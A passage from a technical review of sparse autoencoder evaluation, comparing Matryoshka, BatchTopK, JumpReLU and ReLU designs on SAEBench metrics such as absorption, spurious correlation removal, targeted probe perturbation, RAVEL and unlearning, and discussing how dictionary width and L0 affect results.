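The first-letter test covers only spelling, but absorption and composition should also make decoder directions more similar across the whole dictionary. This can be measured by cosine similarity, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. If a "Lily" latent fully absorbs the female-name direction, its decoder direction becomes an equal mix of the "Lily" and female-name directions, and its cosine similarity with the female-name latent is about 0.71. In composition, latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" both contain the direction for "blue", so their cosine similarity is 0.5 if the underlying directions are at right angles.

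Bussmann and colleagues measured how similar each latent's decoder direction was to its closest match in the dictionary, then averaged the results. The average was considerably lower for Matryoshka SAEs than for the other designs. They interpret this as a sign of less composition, although the measure cannot separate composition from absorption.

They also trained meta-SAEs, which are small SAEs trained on another SAE's decoder directions. If many latents are mixtures of a few common parts, a meta-SAE can rebuild their directions from those parts. The meta-SAEs were trained on a separate pair of SAEs, one BatchTopK and one Matryoshka, with 36,864 latents each. Each meta-SAE had a quarter as many latents as the original SAE and used an average of four of them to rebuild each direction. The meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK's decoder directions and 42% in Matryoshka's, so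 the Matryoshka latents had less in common with one another.

The right amount of sharing is harder to determine, because a language model may represent Monday and Tuesday with overlapping directions, and an accurate SAE would reproduce that overlap. The two measures are informative mainly because they agree with the first-letter test and cover latents unrelated to spelling. By themselves, they would not show that Matryoshka's directions are closer to the model's own features.

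### How the ReLU result reversed

In the beta release, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than the newer designs. Karvonen and colleagues wrote there that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had "significantly worsened feature absorption", and gave this as an example of harm that a reconstruction score can hide.

The beta's JumpReLU SAEs were trained for longer, which was one reason for caution because absorption increases with training time. But the TopK and ReLU SAEs were trained on similar amounts of data, so training time could not explain the difference between them.

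The result reversed in the retrained suite, after the team replaced the ReLU recipe from *Towards Monosemanticity* with a newer one from Anthropic. The beta post had already acknowledged that its ReLU SAEs had many dead latents, and Karvonen and colleagues later attributed the original result to them. An SAE with many dead latents behaves like a narrower one, and narrower SAEs generally show less absorption.

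The absorption metric also changed between the two releases, so dead latents may not be the whole explanation. The final version counts small contributions from many latents, which the beta left out, and this probably worsens ReLU's score more than those of the other designs. Scoring the old SAEs with the new metric would separate the two effects.

Dead latents could in principle make Matryoshka SAEs' absorption scores look better too, since nesting increased the number of dead latents at low L0 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic tests. But they are unlikely to account for a gap as large as 0.05 versus 0.49. Nabeshima's TinyStories SAE had a general latent for female words that still worked alongside specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue", which a shortage of specific latents cannot explain. Still, absorption scores are easier to trust when reported with the share of live latents.

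### Beyond spelling

First-letter features are especially prone to absorption. Every token has exactly one first letter, so the word "short" always implies "starts with S", and many specific tokens could absorb each letter feature. Many other hierarchies are looser. In a toy model by Chanin and colleagues, the parent's latent did not fire alongside the child feature when the hierarchy was strict. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent still fired at 0.67 when both were present. A rate of 0.49 on first letters therefore does not mean that an SAE's other general latents miss half of their cases. The rate also varies widely between letters within the same SAE.

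In a small independent test from August 2026, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, the blogger kubadvorak measured absorption for other properties in Google's public JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2. Absorption was similar for last letters and first letters, but lower for capitalization. A projection metric flagged capitalization absorption on 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% for random directions and 53% for spelling. The original causal metric found none in 727 tokens on Gemma-2-2B and 273 on Gemma-2-9B. The larger model could identify capitalized words with 91% accuracy, so inability to do the task does not explain its zero result.

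kubadvorak suggests that the SAE spreads capitalization over several latents, so that one can stand out in the projections without the model relying on it. This is evidence from one well-sampled property and one family of SAEs. The projection metric in the test also looked for a single dominant latent, as the SAEBench beta did. The final version accepts any positive contribution, so it is probably more prone to this kind of false alarm.

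Even a perfect absorption metric would detect only one kind of failure. An SAE with 26 flawless first-letter latents and nothing else of value would score 0, the best possible result. The metric can also miss hedging, where a main latent mixes in parts of more specific features, because that latent still fires on the right tokens and still supplies the letter's direction. In practice, the beta's ReLU SAEs had low absorption scores for a bad reason.

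*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) excluded absorption from its audit of SAEBench's general quality metrics because it classed absorption as a diagnosis of one specific failure. The audit measured how much the other scores change when the same SAE is scored again with a new random seed, so it provides no such figure for absorption. The 0.44 gap in absorption between Matryoshka and BatchTopK is far larger than any reseed noise the audit found on the other metrics. Smaller differences, such as those among the non-nested designs, are harder to judge without a measurement of the noise in absorption scores.

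## Finding, separating and removing concepts

One SAEBench test uses first letters, which are easy to label, but few researchers train an SAE to study spelling. The five other tests with labelled data use concepts such as professions, languages, countries and biology. Sparse probing measures how well a single latent detects a concept. The other four tests involve changing some latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measure the effect on small classifiers that read the activation, while RAVEL and unlearning measure the effect on the language model's answers.

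Matryoshka SAEs have a large lead on SCR and TPP, a smaller and less consistent one on sparse probing and RAVEL, and none on unlearning. Each row of the table gives the scores for one 65k-latent SAE that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B. The SCR and TPP scores are for removing 20 latents. Higher is better in every column after L0.

| Design | L0 | Sparse probing | SCR | TPP | RAVEL | Unlearning |
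|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 107 | 0.776 | 0.146 | 0.007 | 0.573 | 0.030 |
| BatchTopK | 81 | 0.731 | 0.261 | 0.019 | 0.584 | 0.168 |
| JumpReLU | 83 | 0.718 | 0.255 | 0.022 | 0.582 | 0.133 |
| Matryoshka | 80 | 0.782 | 0.433 | 0.091 | 0.607 | 0.062 |
| ReLU | 220 | 0.808 | 0.182 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.188 |
| BatchTopK | 162 | 0.721 | 0.202 | 0.060 | 0.619 | 0.084 |
| JumpReLU | 167 | 0.709 | 0.231 | 0.053 | 0.630 | 0.308 |
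| Matryoshka | 160 | 0.753 | 0.352 | 0.151 | 0.624 | 0.051 |

### Sparse probing

A typical sparse probing task is to tell whether a short biography describes a nurse. The SAE encodes up to 128 tokens of each text, and the evaluation code averages each latent's activation over those tokens. The code then picks the latent whose average differs most between nurses' biographies and other biographies. It trains a logistic regression on that latent alone, using 4,000 examples, and the regression's accuracy on 1,000 new examples is the score.

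SAEBench averages scores from 35 yes-or-no tasks drawn from five datasets. The tasks cover professions in biographies, the product category and sentiment of Amazon reviews, the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of code on GitHub, and news topics. A high score means that single latents match concepts people have names for, even though SAE training uses no labels.

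Using a single entry of Gemma's raw activation in place of a latent gives an accuracy of 0.65. Every SAE in SAEBench clearly beats that baseline, but Karvonen and colleagues found that the scores differ little across designs, widths or sparsity levels. With five latents per concept instead of one, the SAEs' advantage over principal components grows substantially, which suggests some concepts are spread over several latents.

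Within that narrow range, Matryoshka SAEs do well. Bussmann and colleagues found that they scored best of any design at low L0 and beat BatchTopK at every L0. Among Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs, they also beat BatchTopK at both widths and both sparsity levels, by 0.032 to 0.081. Three of those four gaps are larger than 0.035, which Chanin estimates is the smallest reliable gap between two single scores on this test.

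ReLU SAEs usually come last, but in SAEBench, 65k ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 have the best one-latent scores. Among Ghosh and colleagues' fully trained Gemma SAEs, a 65k ReLU SAE with an L0 of 378 also has the highest score, 0.819. Their ReLU SAEs do well at lower L0 too. At a width of 16k, ReLU ties with Matryoshka at 0.806 near an L0 of 80 and leads by 0.800 to 0.785 near 160.

ReLU's high sparse probing score is odd because ReLU SAEs also have the most feature absorption, and SAEBench groups the two tests together as measures of concept detection. The results may differ because the absorption test counts every token on which the main latent falls short, while sparse probing averages over a whole text, so a latent can miss many tokens and still indicate the subject. ReLU latents also have many weak activations, which could add up to a useful signal over 128 tokens. If this explanation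 is right, ReLU's high score is weak evidence that its latents fire reliably on individual words.

### Spurious correlation removal

Suppose every professor in a training set is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier trained to separate the two professions will learn to use gender as a shortcut. If an SAE has separate latents for gender, deleting them should force the classifier to rely on profession.

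SCR turns this into a score. It builds on SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2024) in which a person inspects the latents and decides which to delete. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which filtered a list of latents chosen by formula. SCR scores with and without the filter correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench uses the formula alone because it is cheaper and avoids the language model's biases.

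The formula ranks latents by their attribution to a second classifier, a linear probe trained to detect gender:

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot w)\,\big(\bar{f}_i^{\,+} - \bar{f}_i^{\,-}\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $w$ is the probe's direction, and the bracketed term is the latent's average activation on biographies of women minus its average on biographies of men. A latent that adds 0.5 to the probe's output per unit of activation, and averages 2.0 on women and 0.2 on men, has an attribution of $0.5 \times 1.8 = 0.9$. A latent with the same average activation on both groups gets 0, even if its direction closely matches the probe's.

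The evaluation code sets the 20 latents with the largest attributions, positive or negative, to zero. It also adds the SAE's original reconstruction error back to the output, so that the deletion is the only change. The biased classifier then has to identify professions in a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. Its score is

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_0}$$

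where $a_0$ is its accuracy before the deletion, $a_1$ its accuracy afterwards, and $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ the accuracy of a classifier that learned the professions from unbiased data. If deleting the latents raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.95, the score is $0.15 / 0.35 = 0.43$. If the deleted latents also carry information about profession, accuracy can fall below 0.60 and the score becomes negative.

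SAEBench applies the test to four pairs of professions, with gender as the shortcut, and to four pairs of product categories, with review sentiment as the shortcut.

Matryoshka has a large lead here, scoring 0.433 to BatchTopK's 0.261 at a width of 65k and an L0 near 80. With the starting accuracy and ceiling in the example above, those scores would mean final accuracies of 0.75 and 0.69. Among Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs with a width of 16k, Matryoshka scores 30% above the next best near an L0 of 80 and 35% above it near 160, which matches the 30–40% margin in SAEBench. At 65k, the margins are 66% and 52%.

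ReLU SAEs score lowest in all four of these comparisons. They also did worse than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs in the 2024 paper, which tested a later layer of Gemma-2-2B. ReLU therefore remained last on SCR even with the improved training recipe that accompanied the reversal on absorption.

The biography task may be too easy to show much about how an SAE represents gender. A forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reran the original SHIFT experiment on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The biased classifier was 63% accurate, and one trained on unbiased data was 93% accurate. Deleting all 55 latents from the original experiment raised the biased classifier's accuracy to 88.5%, or about 0.85 on the SCR scale. Deleting only the ten latents from the SAE at the embedding, before the model has processed any context, raised it to 85.6%, or about 0.75. A new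 classifier trained on text without pronouns and gendered titles was 93.7% accurate.

An SAE could therefore do well on the biographies with latents for words like "she" and "Mr" but no latent for gender itself. This objection applies most directly to half of SAEBench's SCR pairs, since the other half use review sentiment, which is harder to reduce to a short list of words. It also doesn't explain why Matryoshka SAEs score higher than other designs on the same task.

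### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs data with two labels that researchers can make overlap. TPP, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in the same 2024 paper, works with any texts sorted into several classes. SAEBench uses five professions, such as dentist and architect, and five product categories.

Each class has its own linear probe. For each class in turn, the evaluation code deletes the 20 latents that contribute most to that class's probe, then measures the accuracy of every probe. Deleting the dentist latents should damage the dentist probe and leave the architect probe alone. Written in terms of drops in accuracy, the score is

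$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

where $A_j$ is the original accuracy of the probe for class $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the deletion of the latents for class $i$. If the target probe loses 0.20 on average and the other probes lose 0.03, the score is 0.17. The SAEBench paper prints both differences the other way round, which would make this result −0.17, but the published scores follow the convention used here, with higher values for better separation.

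A low TPP score can mean that an SAE lacks completeness or isolation, as Karvonen and colleagues call them. If the SAE spreads "dentist" over hundreds of latents, it lacks completeness, and deleting 20 of them barely affects the dentist probe. If its dentist latents also carry information about other professions, it lacks isolation, and deleting them damages all the probes. The score alone does not show which property is missing.

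Matryoshka's relative lead is even larger on TPP than on SCR. At a width of 65k and an L0 near 80, it scores 0.091, about four times JumpReLU's 0.022. Near an L0 of 160, it scores 0.151, two and a half times BatchTopK's 0.060. Matryoshka also leads at a width of 16k, scoring 0.130 near an L0 of 80, where the next best design scores 0.045, and 0.204 near 160, where the next best scores 0.108. ReLU never exceeds 0.017 in these comparisons, so deleting its 20 chosen latents reduces the target probe's accuracy by less than two percentage points more than it reduces the accuracy of the other probes.

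Nesting could help because a general latent in an early Matryoshka group can cover most of a profession, whereas 20 latents cover only part of it when a large dictionary splits it into many narrow ones. But early Matryoshka latents also fire more often, so deleting 20 of them may just change the activation more. TPP partly guards against this because damage to the other probes lowers the score. SCR has a similar safeguard, since removing information about profession lowers the classifier's accuracy.

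Karvonen and colleagues chose 20 latents as a compromise between capturing a whole concept and keeping the set small enough for a person to inspect. They also tried 5, 10, 50, 100 and 500. The relative differences between designs were consistent from 5 to 50 on both SCR and TPP, but not at 500. Matryoshka's two largest leads are on these metrics, which are also the two most disputed. In a later audit, Chanin advises against using either to evaluate SAEs.

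### RAVEL

RAVEL tests whether an SAE can be used to change one fact in the language model while leaving related facts alone. Huang and colleagues published the original test in 2024 to compare interpretability methods. In SAEBench's example, the aim is to make Gemma treat Paris as a city in Japan and still answer that people there speak French.

The SAE encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo". A learned mask selects some latents, and the evaluation code copies their values from Tokyo to Paris. The SAE's decoded output replaces the model's activation at "Paris", and the model completes the prompt. The cause score measures how often the chosen fact changes to Tokyo's value, and the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same. The final score is the average of the two.

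SAEBench tests facts about cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (birth country, field and gender). It uses the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate. The mask is trained on 7,000 examples, half of which reward changing the chosen fact and half preserving another.

The final score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. Copying no latents would change nothing, giving a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 1, so the practical floor is near 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues obtained 0.87 with a supervised method that learns which directions to swap as well as which to select. Matryoshka's 0.607 near an L0 of 80 therefore covers about 29% of the distance from 0.5 to 0.87, and BatchTopK's 0.584 covers about 23%.

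In SAEBench, Matryoshka is the best design on RAVEL at a width of 65k and an L0 between 40 and 200. Ghosh and colleagues' results only partly support this. At 65k, Matryoshka leads near an L0 of 80, but JumpReLU is slightly ahead near 160, by 0.630 to 0.624. At a width of 16k, Matryoshka trails BatchTopK at both sparsity levels, by 0.013 and 0.009. Karvonen and colleagues warn in their online summary that Matryoshka's improvements may shrink or disappear at smaller widths, which seems to happen on RAVEL.

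These gaps are larger than the 0.004 that Chanin gives as the smallest reliable difference for RAVEL, but they are comparable to the effect of adding the reconstruction error back, which often lowered the score by about 0.02. For that reason, SAEBench leaves the error out of this test, although it adds it back for SCR and TPP. The language model therefore runs on the SAE's imperfect output, so Matryoshka's slightly worse reconstruction may lower its score.

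RAVEL also assumes that a city's country and its language are separate concepts inside the language model. The forum post on SHIFT questions whether such concepts need to be separated. If the model stores "in France" and "speaks French" partly together, an SAE that represents this accurately will lose points.

The kind of intervention may explain why Matryoshka's lead is much smaller on RAVEL than on SCR and TPP. SCR and TPP set latents to zero, which removes a concept only if nearly all the latents that carry it are zeroed. Karvonen and colleagues point out that RAVEL and unlearning can succeed by steering a few key latents, even when the concept is spread over many. On those tasks, a design that collects a concept into fewer latents has less of an advantage.

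### Unlearning

The unlearning test measures how well dangerous knowledge can be removed from the language model without harming its other knowledge. It follows a method by Farrell and colleagues (2024) and uses WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. It checks for side effects with questions on US history, geography, computer science and human aging from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

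The evaluation code first discards latents that fire too often on ordinary Wikipedia text. It then selects the remaining latents that fire most often on text about hazardous biology. Whenever one of these latents fires, the code replaces its value with a large negative number, which pushes the activation away from the latent's direction.

SAEBench tries 16 combinations of two cutoffs for how often a latent may fire on ordinary text, two choices for the number of latents (10 or 20) and four sizes for the negative value. It keeps only the combinations that leave accuracy on the unrelated questions above 99%, then takes the one that lowers biology accuracy the most. Both question sets include only questions that the model originally answers correctly whatever the order of the options, so accuracy starts at 100%. BatchTopK's score of 0.168 in the table means the model now gets about 17% of the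 biology questions wrong.

The designs do not rank consistently on the unlearning test. In SAEBench, ReLU SAEs perform about as well as the others. Ghosh and colleagues call unlearning the evaluation most sensitive to configuration. In their results, when L0 doubles from about 80 to 160 at a width of 65k, BatchTopK's score halves and JumpReLU's more than doubles. More training can also reverse the order. With 50 million training tokens, the 65k ReLU SAE with an L0 of 107 scored 0.137 and the JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 167 scored 0.099. With 500 million, they scored 0.030 and 0.308.

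The scoring rule probably adds to this instability, because it fully counts a combination that keeps accuracy on unrelated questions at 99.1% but discards one that keeps it at 98.9%. A tiny change in side effects can therefore exclude an SAE's best result.

Matryoshka's poor results are more consistent than the differences among the other designs. Of the four designs in Ghosh and colleagues' fully trained Gemma SAEs, it scores lowest in three of the four combinations of width and L0, and second lowest in the fourth. The selection rule may put Matryoshka at a disadvantage because it favours latents that fire often on hazardous biology and almost never elsewhere. Narrow latents fit that rule, whereas a general biology latent may fire on too much ordinary text to qualify. Feature splitting would then be an advantage here, though the scores are too unstable to confirm this.

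Karvonen and colleagues could measure unlearning on only one dataset, because Gemma-2-2B performed too poorly on the other tests they considered. Unlearning scores also depend heavily on the layer. In Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, they were near zero at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, regardless of width.

### Telling the other designs apart

The designs other than Matryoshka and ReLU are as hard to rank on these tests as on the rest of SAEBench. In Ghosh and colleagues' 65k SAEs, BatchTopK does better than JumpReLU on SCR near an L0 of 80 but worse near 160. On TPP, JumpReLU does better near 80 and BatchTopK does better near 160.

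*AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes another variant of TopK, includes a comparison of TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B:

| Layer | Design | Sparse probing | SCR | TPP | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | TopK | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 12 | JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 14 | TopK | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 14 | JumpReLU | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.72 |

JumpReLU leads in seven of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.03. These small gaps do not establish a general advantage, especially since BatchTopK, a close relative of TopK, beats JumpReLU on sparse probing in three of Ghosh and colleagues' four settings.

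Scores from the two papers can't be compared directly. The TPP scores in *AbsTopK* are much higher than those of Ghosh and colleagues' TopK-family and JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer, so the settings must differ. *AbsTopK* also reports unlearning as one minus the original score, so its layer 12 values of 0.88 for TopK and 0.90 for JumpReLU imply originals of 0.12 and 0.10. Those look like ordinary SAEBench scores, for which higher is already better. If so, the subtraction reverses the ranking, and TopK did slightly better than JumpReLU.

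### Best on five of eight

Matryoshka ranks first in SAEBench on five tests, which are absorption and every test described above except unlearning. Karvonen and colleagues make this claim for SAEs with 65k latents on Gemma-2-2B, especially at an L0 between 40 and 200. They write that Matryoshka is often not superior at an L0 above 200.

A heading on the project's web page gives the same count, but the page's text lists four first places and a "near best" on sparse probing. The text fits the evidence better, because Bussmann and colleagues found Matryoshka ahead on sparse probing only at lower L0, and ReLU SAEs have the highest scores overall.

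Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs allow a partial check with four designs. Matryoshka leads on absorption, SCR and TPP in all four combinations of width and L0, where L0 ranges from about 80 to 160. It leads on all five metrics only at a width of 65k and an L0 near 80, though it ties for first on sparse probing in one of the other combinations.

The five metrics also overlap. SCR and TPP choose and delete latents in nearly the same way, and both use the same collections of biographies and Amazon reviews, which also supply some of the sparse probing tasks. If a quirk of those texts favours Matryoshka, it could raise Matryoshka's score on three of the five metrics.

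## How dictionary width and sparsity change the results

Matryoshka's five first places come from SAEs with 65k latents and an L0 between 40 and 200. The ranking can change at other settings, because a wider or sparser dictionary improves some scores and worsens others.

### From 4k to 65k latents

Karvonen and colleagues measured the effect of width by averaging each design's scores at 4k, 16k and 65k latents, using only SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. The designs' L0 values are spread differently within that range, so the averages are better for seeing how one design changes with width than for comparing designs.

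Loss recovered rises with width for every design. In the TopK SAEs that Yin and colleagues measured at an L0 of 80, going from 4k to 65k latents cuts squared error by almost a third and more than halves the damage to the language model's predictions.

Automated interpretability scores also generally rise with dictionary width in SAEBench, but this result is less secure. Among Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs, the score fell in seven of eight comparisons between 16k and 65k. Only two of the eight changes were at least 0.016, which Chanin gives as the smallest reliable difference between two single scores, and both were falls. SAEBench's average gain may come largely from going from 4k to 16k, which Ghosh and colleagues' figures don't cover.

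Absorption gets worse with width for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores fall with width for most designs but generally rise for Matryoshka. They also rise for ReLU between 16k and 65k in the SAEBench paper's chart, although the paper calls Matryoshka the only design whose disentanglement improves with scale. ReLU starts with the lowest score and Matryoshka with the highest, so the improvement does not make ReLU competitive.

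Bussmann and colleagues likewise found that Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all metrics as they widened. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, however, Matryoshka's TPP score fell by more than a quarter between widths of 16k and 65k, both near an L0 of 80 and near 160. The best score among the other designs roughly halved at both sparsity levels. TPP is a noisy metric, but nesting appears to reduce the loss from widening without always removing it.

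### Up to a million latents

The public *Gemma Scope* collection (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) includes much wider SAEs, in a series that runs from about 16,000 to a million latents on three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Karvonen and colleagues scored this series and found that, on both models, loss recovered and automated interpretability improved consistently with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. The whole series uses JumpReLU, so these results can't show whether Matryoshka SAEs would still perform well at a million latents.

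In the SAEBench beta, Karvonen and colleagues found that wider dictionaries were strictly worse for sparse probing at early layers of Gemma-2-2B and gave mixed results at later layers. They suggest that later layers may hold more abstract features.

### Why a wider dictionary can do worse

Karvonen and colleagues think feature splitting is the main cause, since it can spread a concept across so many latents that no small group captures all of it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers theoretical support. Its mathematical analysis of the training objective shows that as an SAE gets wider, its categories keep getting finer until every direction in the data has its own latent.

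Measurements on trained SAEs fit this account. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that when an SAE's width doubles, only a third of the latents in the larger SAE represent new concepts. The rest cover concepts similar to those in the smaller one. Bussmann and colleagues also used meta-SAEs, which rebuild decoder directions from common parts. They found that shared structure increased in BatchTopK SAEs as width grew from 2,304 to 36,864 latents but stayed roughly constant in Matryoshka SAEs. This test deletes no latents, so the number deleted cannot explain the result.

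Deleting a fixed number of latents could explain why SCR falls in wider dictionaries, however. Deleting 20 latents removes about 0.5% of a 4k dictionary but only 0.03% of a 65k one. In the beta, Karvonen and colleagues found smaller SAEs clearly better at low L0 when the number of deletions was fixed, but neither size had a clear advantage when they allowed up to 500 deletions. For the final paper, they compared 16k and 65k SAEs at six settings from 5 to 500 deletions, and most designs still did worse at 65k.

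The fixed number is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, but the comparison still deletes the same number of latents at both widths. Deleting 5 latents from a 16k SAE and 20 from a 65k one would remove the same fraction of each. The results at 500 deletions are also weak evidence, since Chanin found that SCR scores at that setting fall as an SAE trains.

Undertraining is another possible cause, because SAEBench trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 80, the average latent fires about 9.8 million times in a 4k SAE and 610,000 times in a 65k one. But SAEBench's 16k SAEs had reached most of their final scores on many metrics by 50 million tokens, when the average latent at that L0 would have fired about 244,000 times. The average latent in a 65k SAE reaches that count after 200 million tokens. Rare latents fire much less often, so longer training might still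 improve them.

Undertraining is a particularly poor explanation for absorption in wide SAEs, because absorption increases with training and an undertrained SAE should therefore show less of it. In the Gemma Scope series, Lieberum and colleagues trained the 16k SAEs on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent SAEs on 16 billion and the widths between on 8 billion, so some of the extra absorption in the widest SAEs may come from their longer training.

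### A case where width helped removal

Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, found that wider dictionaries could make unlearning more selective. They taught four language models facts about invented authors, then suppressed the latents that fired more strongly on one author than on the others. Their selectivity score divides the rise in loss on the target author by the rise on the others, so a score of 1 means both rose equally.

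| Language model | Selectivity at 4k | Selectivity at 64k | Overlap at 4k | Overlap at 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 | 0.960 | 0.964 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 | 0.902 | 0.805 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 | 0.902 | 0.801 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 | 0.944 | 0.331 |

Overlap is the number of live latents active on both the target and the other authors, divided by the number active on either. It fell in the three models where selectivity rose, which suggests that the wider dictionaries separated the authors better.

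All these SAEs use ReLU, one of the two designs whose SCR scores improved with width in SAEBench, so the result may not carry over to TopK or JumpReLU. Hatua and colleagues also used the same sparsity settings at every width instead of matching L0. Selectivity is a ratio, so it can rise even if the model forgets less about the target author, as long as the damage to its knowledge of the other authors shrinks faster.

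How much extra width helps can also depend on the training method. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports that its own method, BeFOND, gained more from extra width than either baseline it tested.

### The best L0 for each task

Width also changes the fraction of latents active at a given L0. An L0 of 80 is about 2% of a 4k dictionary but 0.12% of a 65k one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that the behaviour of ReLU SAEs at a given L0 shifted with width, and suggests considering the active fraction alongside L0.

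The next table combines the patterns Karvonen and colleagues report in the paper and on the project's web page. The unlearning entry also uses scores from Ghosh and colleagues.

| Metric | L0 with the best scores |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Low |
| SCR | Usually 20 to 200 |
| Sparse probing | Often moderate, but varies by layer; above 200 for 65k ReLU SAEs |
| Absorption | High |
| Loss recovered | High |
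| TPP | Above 400 |
| RAVEL | Above 400 |
| Unlearning | No consistent range |

The difference between SCR and TPP is surprising, because both tests delete latents and measure the effect on classifiers. In Ghosh and colleagues' 65k Matryoshka SAEs, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 lowered SCR by about a fifth and raised TPP by two thirds. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, which would lower TPP and RAVEL scores, but it should lower SCR too. Alternatively, latents in a denser SAE may fire more often, so deleting 20 of them does more damage to the target classifier. That would raise TPP more than SCR, where deleting too much can also remove the information about profession that the classifier needs.

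Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. This range avoids the poor reconstruction and high absorption of very sparse SAEs, and is still low enough for good interpretability and SCR scores. They chose it by judgement, and it excludes the best values for TPP and RAVEL. It suits someone who wants one SAE for many purposes, though someone with a single task can choose the L0 that works best for it.

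### The argument that a wrong L0 gives wrong features

SAEBench treats L0 as a setting to adjust to the task. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, set by how many features are active in the language model, and that an SAE whose L0 is far from this value learns the wrong features.

The simplest test used five artificial features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When another SAE started from the correct solution and was trained with an L0 of 1.8, its latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first. When the first feature instead tended not to occur with the others, those latents took on a negative component of it.

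This is a form of feature hedging, with a different cause. The dictionary has enough latents for all the features, but too few of them can fire at once. Suppose latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is also present, but latent $j$ misses the cut. Call this event $A$, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. If latent $i$'s direction tilts towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the expected squared error changes at the rate

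$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

The rate is negative because the tilted latent recovers some of the missing feature. The tilt also adds error when feature $j$ is absent or its own latent is firing, but that error grows only as $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always helps. Training therefore moves away from the correct dictionary whenever event $A$ can happen. The proof leaves out bias terms and always gives a positive tilt, so it does not explain the negative parts in the experiment.

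A larger test had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. Every latent mixed several features when the L0 was 5, but many latents were still correct when it was 18. Starting with an L0 that was too high and lowering it to 11 during training also produced correct features, but an SAE that started with an L0 that was too low never fully recovered.

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. The trained SAE would therefore look better on a plot of reconstruction against L0, even though its dictionary is wrong. This matters for SAEBench because its reconstruction rankings are clearest below an L0 of 100. If the correct L0 for Gemma is higher, BatchTopK's small lead over Matryoshka in that range may partly come from mixing features.

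Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of it. Mixing the same feature into many latents makes their decoder directions more alike, and in the 50-feature test the average similarity between pairs was lowest at the true L0. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing on more than 100 tasks worked best near the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer SAEBench uses, they estimate a correct L0 of 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

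The evidence shows more clearly when an L0 is too low than which L0 is right. On one Gemma layer, similarity stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0. The layer 12 probing test used 16 latents per concept, whereas SAEBench's main test uses one, and the best L0 may differ between them. The correct L0 should also depend on width. In the 50-feature test, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11 when the SAE had only 25 latents. An estimate from 32,768 latents is therefore probably too high for a 4k SAE and may be too low for a 65k one.

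A high L0 hurts some SAE designs more than others. At high L0, JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing, perhaps because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold. BatchTopK uses a single threshold for all latents, so some may fire too often and others too rarely.

Automated interpretability scores, by contrast, are best at low L0, but the test checks only when a latent fires. A latent can therefore score well by firing on the right text even if its decoder direction contains parts of other features. This mixing matters more when a researcher steers the language model with the latent, because increasing its activation would strengthen several features at once.

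### Choosing a width, L0 and design

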